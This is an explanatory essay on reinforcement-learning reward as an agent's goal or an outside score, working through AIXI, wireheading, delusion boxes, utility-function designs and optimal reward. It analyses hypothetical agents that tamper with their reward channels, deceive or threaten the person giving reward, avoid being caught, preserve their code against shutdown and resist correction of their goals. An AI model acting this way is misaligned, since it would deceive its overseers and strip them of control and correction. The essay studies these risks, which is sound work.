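# Whether reward is an agent's objective or an external evaluation of its design

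## Reward in reinforcement learning and two ways to read it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. Each attempt receives a numerical score, called reward, and over many attempts the higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and race simulated cars. It is now also a regular stage in training large language models, where the reward may come from tests that check an answer or from a second model fitted to human judgements.

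People often say that a reinforcement learning program wants reward or tries to get it. This may be literally true of some programs, but for others it may be a loose way of saying that training favours programs that score well, whatever those programs are trying to do. The difference matters most when a capable agent finds a way to get high reward without doing the intended task.

### The basic terms

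The standard account splits the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, always a single number, and a new state. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain this in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), the field's usual textbook, using the example of an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when its battery is low, go home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

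Often the agent receives only a partial observation of the environment's state and has to keep its own running estimate of the rest, as Murphy (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it acts: for each state, a probability for each available action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards, and that figure is the return:

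$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86 at the start, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts.

The value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a given policy. Value and reward can differ greatly. The can-collecting robot receives no reward on its way home to recharge, yet going home can be its best action because a charged robot can search again.

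Sutton and Barto write in the book's *Introduction* that an agent's "sole objective" is to collect as much reward as it can in the long term. They also write, "we always consider the reward computation to be external to the agent". The machinery that computes the reward may be inside the robot's casing or an animal's body, but it still counts as part of the environment, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could change it at will would hardly have a task. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, though the agent may know a good deal about how its actions lead to reward.

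Writers don't all draw the line between agent and environment in the same place. Murphy has a diagram in which the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with a goal it holds, but a few pages later defines the standard decision process with the environment sending the reward. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) gives a practical reason for keeping reward outside the agent. An experimenter can then compare several agents against one standard, which stops being possible once each agent has its own. That is a good reason to have a common standard, but it has no bearing on what the agents want.

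### The objective reading and the evaluation reading

The objective reading takes reward to be what the agent itself is trying to obtain. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter adopt it outright in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), where the agent's goal is "simply to maximise the amount of reward it receives". They wanted a definition of intelligence that would not tie each agent to a single built-in goal, so they made reward part of what the agent perceives. The fixed aim of getting more reward could then represent whatever task an environment set.

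The evaluation reading takes reward to be a score that someone outside gives to the agent's design, whatever the agent is trying to do. Sam Ringer defends this reading in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022). In ordinary training, the model acts in a batch of episodes, and a separate function scores what it did. An optimisation procedure then alters the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely, but the model never receives the score. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from the ones that do, rather than to teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits. After enough generations, the dogs would sit on command without ever having been given a biscuit.

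Ringer is right about the common set-up, but an engineer can also feed the reward to the model as an input, and in Legg and Hutter's framework the reward is always an input. Even a model that never receives the reward could in principle aim at it, if the model has learned from its training text that a score exists. People likewise work for a reputation after their death, though they won't be alive to perceive it.

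The two readings differ along a more general distinction that Raymond Douglas describes in *Optimisation* (2026). When something is very good at achieving an outcome, its behaviour may be guided by predictions about how to achieve that outcome, or a process may have selected the behaviour because it achieves the outcome. Douglas adds that the two are not a perfect binary. A reward-seeker, meaning an agent that chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded, is guided by predictions. Reading reward as an external evaluation requires only that a process selected the agent's behaviour.

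The textbook contains both readings, a few lines apart. Sutton and Barto first call reward the agent's sole objective, then call the reward signal "the primary basis for altering the policy", which describes how a training procedure uses the number. They also mention evolutionary methods, which run many fixed policies, each for a while, and carry the ones that collect the most reward into the next generation, along with random variations of them. These policies learn nothing while they run and don't need access to their own scores.

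Some of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which can mean either the whole learning system, including its update rule, or the policy that training produces. The claim that the agent maximises reward may be a fair description of the system but a false one of the policy.

### Three questions that people run together

The claim that reinforcement learning agents maximise reward can mean that reward is the agent's goal by definition, that trained agents in fact come to pursue reward, or that designers should write the reward function as a statement of what they want. Sutton and Barto move between these meanings in two sentences without distinguishing them. They write that "The agent always learns to maximize its reward", and so we must choose rewards such that an agent maximising them also achieves our goals. The first claim is about what training produces, although it sounds like a definition,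 and the advice depends on it.

The statement is harmless as a definition. Legg and Hutter can stipulate that an agent pursues reward and prove things about such agents, but nobody can predict from that stipulation what a particular neural network will do after a month of training. If the network pursues something else, it falls outside the definition. Olli Järviniemi makes this point in a review of Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay that argues against the objective reading for trained networks. Järviniemi writes that some people believe agents optimise reward by definition or by design, when this is "a highly non-trivial claim that needs to be argued for". Järviniemi later added that various forms of reward-seeking are nonetheless very likely. The two positions are consistent, because one can reject the definition as an argument and still accept the prediction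 on other grounds.

Whether trained agents pursue reward is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between training methods and between agents. The question is also ambiguous, because an agent might care about its reward in the current episode or over its whole future, and it might care about the number a computer records or the approval that number represents. Järviniemi complains that "maximising reward" can refer to several things, which makes it hard to assume that agents do it.

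The designer's question is about engineering. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding what one wants achieved, without adding hints about how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A reward that follows this advice can still omit something the designer wants. In one of their exercises, a maze robot earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Escaping after ten thousand steps earns the same reward as escaping after ten, so the reward gives the robot no incentive to hurry.

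In practice, designers don't always follow this advice. Mathewson recounts how OpenAI's team trained its system for the video game Dota on a weighted mixture of in-game signals, chosen by people who knew the game well. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, training ran an order of magnitude slower. The mixture misstated the team's goal, which was to win, but it was plainly the better training tool. Sony's racing program shows the risk of rewarding something other than the goal. Rewarded for progress around the track, it could learn to follow a fast opponent rather than risk overtaking, until the designers added a reward for passing.

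Turner starts instead from how reward changes a network, and concludes that designers should stop treating reward functions as descriptions of what is good. The claim that trained agents pursue something other than reward is not enough to establish this, because a statement of goals might still be convenient for training. The designer's goals also need not be the agent's. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, examines the conjecture that maximising expected total reward can express any goal, and distinguishes the case where a designer holds the preferences from the case where the agent does.

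### The trash robot and its button

Turner's essay describes an AI that learns to put trash in a trash can while a human presses a button to reward it. To add numbers to this example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of trash it puts away. The robot can now reach a button that would give it a reward of 10 even if it moved no trash. Someone can also disconnect the reward channel, so that the robot can still put trash away but gets no reward for it.

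| What the robot does | Is trash put away? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a piece away, channel connected | Yes | 1 |
| Presses the button | No | 10 |
| Puts a piece away, channel disconnected | Yes | 0 |

During training, the button was out of reach and the channel was always connected, so only the situation in the top row occurred. A robot that cares about trash and a robot that cares about the number would have behaved identically, so the training record doesn't show which one was trained.

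On the objective reading, a robot will press the button if it understands what the button does. How long it will wait for the reward depends on the discount rate. Suppose it chooses once between a piece of trash that gives a reward of 1 on the next step and a button that gives 10 later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it still prefers the button if the 10 arrives 21 steps after the trash's reward would have, when the 10 is worth about 1.09, but not at 22 steps, when it is worth about 0.98. If the reward channel is disconnected, the same robot has no reason to touch the trash, though it may have a reason to reconnect the channel. These predictions assume that the robot knows its situation. A robot that doesn't know what the button does will walk past it, and one that doesn't notice the disconnection will keep tidying, but neither behavior would show that the robot is indifferent to reward.

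The evaluation reading supplies only the scores in the right-hand column. By this reward function, a robot that presses the button is the better design, even if people wanted a clean floor. But the reading leaves open what the robot will do. The robot might want trash in the can and ignore the button, or it might want reward and press the button. Because the evaluation reading is compatible with both, a robot that presses the button is not evidence against it, whereas a robot that knows what the button does and could easily press it but doesn't is evidence against the objective reading, at least for that robot.

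Turner's test compares the lower two rows of the table. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without reward. For the robot, that means pressing the button and leaving the trash on the floor when it could have put the trash away with the channel disconnected. A choice between the button and ordinary, rewarded tidying would be a weaker test because both options carry some reward.

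The test depends only on which choices an agent makes, whatever its reasons. Turner says an agent can qualify without any internal representation of reward, so the class is wider than that of reward-seekers. A robot might press the button out of habit, because it once hit it by accident and training strengthened the movement. It might also want the button for some further purpose. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, says an AI would probably want control of the button to keep others from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. Requiring the agent to reliably choose reward helps rule out habit if testers vary the setting enough, but it helps less in ruling out an ulterior motive.

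Turner also considers a version of the choice for people, and the result does not fully support the essay's argument. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they badly needed the calories. It is unclear how much this shows about reward, since Turner says he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals.

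An agent that fails the test may still not care about the task. Ringer discusses an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun, in which they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right, missing both the coin and the reward. Similarly, the trash robot might care about neither the floor nor the number, and have learned to carry small objects to one corner of the room. The test is unnecessary for some robots. If the designer has programmed the robot to predict the reward from each action and take the action with the highest predicted reward, it will press the button once its predictions include the reward from doing so.

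## Agents built to maximise reward, and agents built to maximise an outcome

When designers program an agent to take the action with the highest predicted reward, reward is the agent's objective by construction. The remaining question is how such agents behave once they can access the mechanism that delivers their reward. Theorists have also designed agents that plan in the same way but aim at an outcome in the world. It is a separate question whether ordinary training produces networks that resemble either kind.

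### AIXI's decision rule

The standard example is AIXI, an agent that exists only as mathematics. Marcus Hutter devised it to show what a perfectly rational agent would do in a world it knows nothing about, except that some computer program could generate it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, names learning and planning as its two key elements. Both appear in a rule that fits on one line:

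$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In each cycle $k$, up to the last cycle $m$, the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a computer that can run any program. For each future it considers, the agent keeps only the programs that, given its actions, would produce both everything it has seen so far and that future. Each program's weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket contains the sum of the rewards from the current cycle to the last. The alternating sums and maxima represent the agent's planning, in which it averages over what the environment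 may send next and assumes it will respond to each possibility with its best available action. The arg max gives the first action of the best plan.

Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's history, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and that one cycle remains. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. The left lever gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is true and 0 otherwise. The right lever gives a reward of 10 if the longer program is true and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.89 for the left lever and 1.11 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right one, even though it will probably get no reward.

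*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Other agents can still get more reward in some environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, though Hutter reports that approximations have learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules.

The square bracket in AIXI's equation contains only rewards. If an engineer rewards AIXI for putting trash in a can, its calculations include the trash only as part of an explanation for its rewards.

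### Why such an agent takes over its reward channel

In any physical set-up, reward reaches the agent through some mechanism, such as a sensor and a program that turns its readings into a score. An agent that can alter this mechanism may get more reward that way than by doing its task. Researchers call this wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire running to the pleasure centres of their brains. The argument that a reward-maximising planner will do the same has four premises:

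1. The agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted total reward.
2. Its model of the world correctly predicts what would happen to its reward if the mechanism changed.
3. It has some action that would make the mechanism pay more than the task can.
4. It does not expect the change to have consequences, such as a shutdown, that would cost it more reward than it gains.

If all four premises are true, the agent alters the mechanism because that action has the highest predicted total reward. For AIXI, the first premise is true by definition. The others depend on the agent's circumstances, and a designer could try to make any of them false.

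It is hard to rule out that a capable agent will have an accurate model. People can easily see how such exploits would raise reward, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) finds no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not see it too. More evidence also tends to make the problem worse. In the interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, from the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. While the camera has a clear view of the box, the agent's data fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward follows the number on the box, and that reward follows whatever number the camera reads. The agent could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it up to the camera.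 The reward would rise, which refutes the hypothesis about the box but is consistent with the one about the camera. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the general point that an agent may conclude that the sending of the reward was itself the goal, and that no observation can refute this.

How sure must the agent be before it acts? Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, work out a sufficient level of confidence. They give the agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own observations, including the reward, before they arrive. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would earn by honest work in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because a real box pays 1. Not using it is worth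 at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, once}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5, a probability above 0.67 is enough. If it earns 0.9, the probability must be above 0.91, since an agent that already does well has less to gain. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as certain as it needs to be. If a designer could keep it from exploring the mechanism, that assumption would fail and the argument would no longer hold.

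An agent kept away from the wiring may still have other ways to control its reward. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch imagines an AIXI that receives its reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button. It could threaten or deceive Bob, or find someone else to press the button. Because the reward mechanism includes a person, even an agent that can only talk has ways to influence it.

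Penalties also offer limited protection against tampering. An agent that controls its reward channel can block any penalty delivered as a low reward. The threat of shutdown can deter an agent that expects to be caught, because shutdown ends all future reward, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid being caught. Ring and Orseau study a simple case in which the environment can replace the agent's program with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets its own reward to zero. The optimal reward-maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its code, because its reward is already at the maximum and it can lose reward only if its program is replaced. They argue from this special case that real agents could behave in the same way under reasonable circumstances, but they do not prove it.

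### Moving the utility calculation inside the agent

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. The alternative is to give the agent a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each possible history of its actions and observations. An observation-utility agent predicts the histories that would follow from each action, scores them with its current utility function, and takes the action with the highest expected score.

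The researcher Abram Demski explains the difference by where a box that calculates utility is placed. In one design, the box sits in the world, registers what happens and sends the agent a reward. The agent learns to predict this reward and plans to maximise it, so it will change or remove the box if doing so brings more reward. In the other design, the agent uses the same box to evaluate the futures it is considering. It uses the current box even to evaluate a future in which it has altered the box.

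Suppose the trash robot has 100 steps left, with no discounting, and puts away four pieces of trash every five steps. Its box gives a reward of 1 for each piece. With a single command, which takes no time, the robot can alter the box to give 1 at every step whatever happens. After that, every course of action scores the same, so suppose the robot stops tidying.

| Plan | Pieces put away | Total the box would then send | Score by the box as it is now |
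|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the box alone | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Alter the box | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A reward-maximising robot and an observation-utility robot have the same box and make the same predictions about what would happen, differing only in which column they use to choose. The first compares 80 with 100 and alters the box, while the second compares 80 with 0 and leaves it alone.

The reward-maximiser's choice depends on how likely the alteration is to work. If it works with probability $p$, and otherwise people notice and switch the robot off before it receives any reward, altering the box has an expected reward of $100p$, so the robot does it only if $p$ is above 0.8. At $p = 0.5$ it tidies the floor, as the observation-utility robot does. The two would behave differently only once the reward-maximiser got better at avoiding notice.

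A commenter on Heinisch's essay doubts that rearranging the equations can help, arguing that any machine has to compute its measure of success somewhere and so will end up changing that measure, whatever its designers call it. The objection holds for a machine that chooses actions by predicting the future output of that computation. An observation-utility agent instead applies the computation to the events it predicts. The robot in the table knows that an altered box would produce 100, but that doesn't raise the score of a plan to alter it. Damage or a programming error could still alter the box, but the robot has no reason to alter it.

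### Protecting the inputs

The new design stops the agent from wanting to change its utility function, but not from feeding that function false information. Ring and Orseau show this with their delusion box, which they offer to agents with other aims as well as to reward-maximisers.

The goal-seeking agent has a built-in utility function that gives 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal. It also uses the delusion box, which it programs to display the shortest sequence of observations that would count as success. A trash robot of this kind could leave its utility function untouched and show its own camera a picture of a clean floor. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores points for guessing its next observation, uses the box to make its observations predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it scores by ruling out possible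 environments and would learn little from a display it had programmed itself.

To predict whether an agent will deceive itself, one has to know what its utility function takes as input, not just that it has one. Reward-maximisers also have a utility function, which returns the latest reward. In fact, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns its highest value to exactly that behaviour.

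*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent should use its actions and observations to infer a model of the world, including the parts it can't see, and then compute utility from the state of that modelled world. Hibbard gives the example of an owner whose two dogs are out of sight, probably resting in the kitchen. The owner cares whether the dogs are happy, judges this from a mental picture of the house, and doesn't want to be fooled about it.

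One of Hibbard's worked examples shows why an agent of this kind would keep its observations honest. Think of a lamp that is either on or off, and that changes at random at most once every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess on the previous step matches the lamp's actual state. It can also override its own view of the lamp and display whatever it likes. If it keeps watching the lamp, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and has an even chance on the fourth, which gives an average of

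$$\tfrac34\times 1+\tfrac14\times\tfrac12 = 0.875.$$

If it overrides its view, it loses track of the lamp and averages 0.5. An agent that scored its guesses against the display would override its view, since it could then make the display match every guess and average 1.

The agent's need for information protects it against self-deception, so the protection weakens where that need disappears. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. Such an agent would have no reason either to deceive itself or to avoid doing so. Hibbard also argues from two small examples rather than a general proof.

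### When self-modification is harmless

In AIXI's formula, actions can change the environment but not the program that chooses them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this separation as common in traditional models of rational action. A physical agent, however, is made of parts it might be able to modify. Even if it would never fool its senses, it might still rewrite its goals.

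Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied when it would do so. In their model every action has two components: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function or policy it will have on the next step. They compare agents that value the future in different ways. Write $u_t$ for the agent's utility function at time $t$ and $h_k$ for the history up to time $k$. A "hedonistic" agent and a "realistic" agent maximise the following expected totals:

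$$\text{hedonistic: } \mathbb{E}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k) \qquad\qquad \text{realistic: } \mathbb{E}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)$$

The agents behave differently because of the subscript on $u$. The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have by then. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so it gets the highest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, by adopting a function that returns 1 for everything. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that total is 100, however badly the original task goes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and, instead of a move, submits a command that permanently sets its utility to 1.

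The realistic agent judges the whole future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how its later self will act. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it selects will also choose optimally by the original utility function. At each step, a new policy that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value than the old one, so an optimal agent does not adopt it.

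An agent that judges outcomes by its present utility function has a reason to leave that function alone only if it correctly predicts how a change would affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues describe an "ignorant" agent, which uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. An ignorant trash robot would expect to keep tidying as before, and so to put away 80 pieces whether or not it altered the box. It would therefore be indifferent to altering the box and might do so by accident.

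A two-step game from the discussion of Heinisch's essay shows how an agent can benefit from foreseeing a change to its utility function. The agent chooses A or B twice. Its present utility function assigns 10 to the sequence AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB, but a program will swap the values of AA and AB between the two choices. An agent that ignores the swap chooses A first, expecting 10. Its later self then prefers AB and chooses B, which yields −1 by the original values. An agent that foresees the swap chooses B first, because its later self will then choose B again, which yields 1.

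Hibbard had earlier shown that an agent will not rewrite itself if it changes its policy only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties in favour of a change. It assumes that the agent knows the effects of each modification, and Everitt and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as future work. They also concede that a realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since they measure it by the same utility function that the agent maximises. The less obvious finding is that an agent loses this performance if it either uses its future utility function or fails to foresee its own future choices.

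*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, applies the principle to reinforcement learning. The agent plans with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function. It may still gain by tampering with its inputs. In the 2016 chess example, the original utility function returns the reward that the program receives, and Everitt and colleagues state in a footnote that their theorem does not rule out tampering with the chessboard program so that it gives reward without a win. To protect against both kinds of tampering, a designer has to make the agent evaluate plans with its current utility function and define that function over something other than incoming signals.

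### Finding the outcome and specifying it

In Hibbard's proposal, the designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function can only describe what to look for in that model. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because the designer can supply the whole model in advance. In the physical world, a utility function such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" works only if the agent's learned model contains something that corresponds to John Smith and something that corresponds to his health. The description may match nothing, or several things, and the match may change as the agent learns. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write workable descriptions, but he assumes the algorithms for matching them to the model without supplying them.

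An agent can also find the right object but be wrong about it, because wanting an accurate model does not guarantee having one. A follow-up note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and dies trying to dry their hair.

Even with a perfect match, the designer may have described the wrong outcome. The trash robot's utility function counts pieces put away, so a robot that never touches its box and sees the room perfectly could still tip out the can and fill it again, adding to its count each time. It would be pursuing an outcome in the world, as its designer intended, but the outcome would be bad.

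Heinisch calls the utility-function approach "strictly harder" than using rewards, because the designer must know the function ahead of time, and "strictly safer" for the same reasons. The first claim is persuasive, because defining good work in advance is harder than recognising it when it appears, which is all that giving rewards requires. The second claim is too strong. A well-chosen utility function removes the incentive to tamper, but a badly chosen one can do as much harm as a seized reward channel. Under the 2016 theorem, a realistic agent also protects whatever function it starts with, so it will resist if the designers try to correct a mistake in it.

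Designers might tell the agent to satisfy people so that they don't have to describe the outcome in detail. The agent could then manipulate people as it might have manipulated a reward mechanism, by changing what they want to something easy to provide. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator, and suggests judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. If the agent uses today's values to judge next year's world, it gains nothing by changing what people will want next year. But it will also ignore it when people change their minds on their own.

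Dewey proposed that the agent begin unsure of its utility function and learn it from evidence. Everitt and colleagues warn, however, that if learning works by replacing the utility function with a new one, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

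## Reward as the designer's score for an agent with goals of its own

The utility-function designs are meant to make the agent pursue whatever its designer wants. A designer can also judge the agent by one standard and give it a different goal to pursue. In some simulations, this produced agents that served their designers far better.

### Two functions instead of one

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) framed the idea in evolutionary terms as a search problem, which later work calls the optimal reward problem. A fitness function $F$ gives a score to a whole history $h$, the full record of an agent's life. The agent learns instead from a reward function $r$, which gives a number to each state it passes through, much as animals pursue food and play rather than descendants.

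Let $A(r)$ be an agent that learns from $r$, let $P$ be the distribution of environments it might be born into, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions available. The optimal reward function is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

To evaluate a candidate $r$, the designer places the agent in a randomly drawn environment $E$, lets it learn from $r$ for a lifetime, scores the resulting history with $F$, and averages the scores over many lifetimes. The agent's search for behaviour that brings it more $r$ therefore runs inside the designer's search for the $r$ whose pursuit brings the most $F$. If $\mathcal{R}$ includes a reward that copies $F$, the optimal reward cannot do worse than the copy.

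*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) describes the two functions as separating evaluation from guidance, whereas ordinary practice uses one reward for both. For the same agent, $F$ is then the external evaluation of its design and $r$ is its objective.

### The hungry and thirsty agent

The first experiment takes place on a 6 by 6 grid, divided into four areas by barriers with gaps in them. For each lifetime, the program puts food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and leaves them there. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one time step. After it drinks, its thirst has a 0.1 chance of returning at each later step. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. It gains one point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry, and nothing for drinking.

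The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally acts at random. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps. The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so a reward function amounted to four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions, and this one produced the most fitness:

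| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by a further 0.04 per step. The reward of 1.0 for an agent that is fed but thirsty looks odd, but that state is rare. It occurs only if thirst returns on the step right after a meal.

A reward based on fitness alone has one value for being fed and another for everything else, so it ignores thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties around that did better than no penalty. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but those agents ate too rarely.

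The thirst penalty helps because water is useful only as a means to food. If only eating is rewarded, the agent gets nothing for drinking until it has crossed the grid and eaten, and Q-learning has to pass the credit back along that route one step at a time. With the penalty, the agent's reward improves as soon as it drinks. The agent still has to learn the route, because the food and water are in different places in each lifetime. The reward function can only build in that drinking helps, because only that is true in every lifetime.

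### Empty boxes

In the second experiment, the food is in two boxes in randomly chosen corners. The agent has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, while the box is half-open, because the food escapes after that. An open box has a 0.1 chance of closing at each step. In the simpler version of the experiment, a closed box always contains food. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions that depended on hunger and the state of the boxes.

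In another version of the experiment, lifetimes lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000, so the agent could not earn any fitness in that half. The best reward function here gave 0.5 for being fed with both boxes open and 0.3 for being fed with one open. A hungry agent received −0.01 while a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening even an empty box reduced its penalty by 0.04 for one step.

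Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which earned nothing on the designer's score. When food appeared, they immediately began eating at close to their full rate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that opening a box leads to food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues also report in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box until it closed, while agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the two. The trip takes fewer than ten steps on average and a box takes about ten to close, so running back and forth yields more food.

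### Why a limited agent can do better with a different goal

Short lifetimes might not explain all of this. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent with enough time in an unchanging world could learn to maximise fitness from a simple fitness-based reward, but they also describe a case in which more time would not help.

A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it eats one, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it gets there, and it plans with a model that ignores where it has already looked, so it keeps expecting worms where it found them before. In lifetimes of 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating worms ate about one each, because they got stuck. Birds that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to actions the bird had not tried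 recently, and birds with that reward function ate about 409.

In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) ran longer trials and included a bird that keeps track of the corridors it has checked. That bird ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful bird with the best reward. The reward made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

Giving an agent a different reward from the designer's can help, even though an agent that is bad at maximising the designer's reward will usually be bad at maximising others too. Sorg argues that the designer benefits only from what the agent does, regardless of how well it does by its own reward. If an agent makes predictable mistakes, the designer can choose a reward that leads it to useful behaviour in spite of them.

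The best reward may reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's fish-or-bait experiment, the designer scores each fish the agent eats as 1 and each worm as 0.04. Worms are easy to get, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm to the water without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. In lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best reward function for those lifetimes strongly rewarded eating worms and strongly penalized eating fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it rewarded eating fish and penalized eating worms. Agents whose reward kept the designer's ranking did not switch to fish until lifetimes reached 40,000 steps.

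The advantage of a separate reward disappears when the agent's limits do. Let $V(A,r)$ be the designer's expected score from agent $A$ with reward $r$, and let $r_F$ be the designer's own reward. Then

$$V(A_{\text{limited}},r_F)\ \le\ V(A_{\text{limited}},r^*)\ \le\ V(A_{\text{unlimited}},r_F)\ =\ V(A_{\text{unlimited}},r^*).$$

The first inequality is true because the search for $r^*$ includes $r_F$. The equality is true because an unlimited agent with the designer's reward already does as well as any agent could, so a different reward can't improve its performance.

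Sorg tested this by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was never more than eight steps away. With no planning, the bird acted at random under any reward, and with eight or more steps of planning, the designer's reward was the best. A different reward helped only when the bird planned between one and seven steps ahead, where it sometimes helped as much as planning two or more extra steps.

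These comparisons leave out the computing time needed to find a good reward, which might be better spent on making the agent plan further ahead. Bratman and colleagues tested this by fixing the computing time available for each decision. Agents that spent part of it learning a better reward did better by the designer's score than agents that spent all of it planning. This happened in the board game Othello and in some small worlds built to show the effect.

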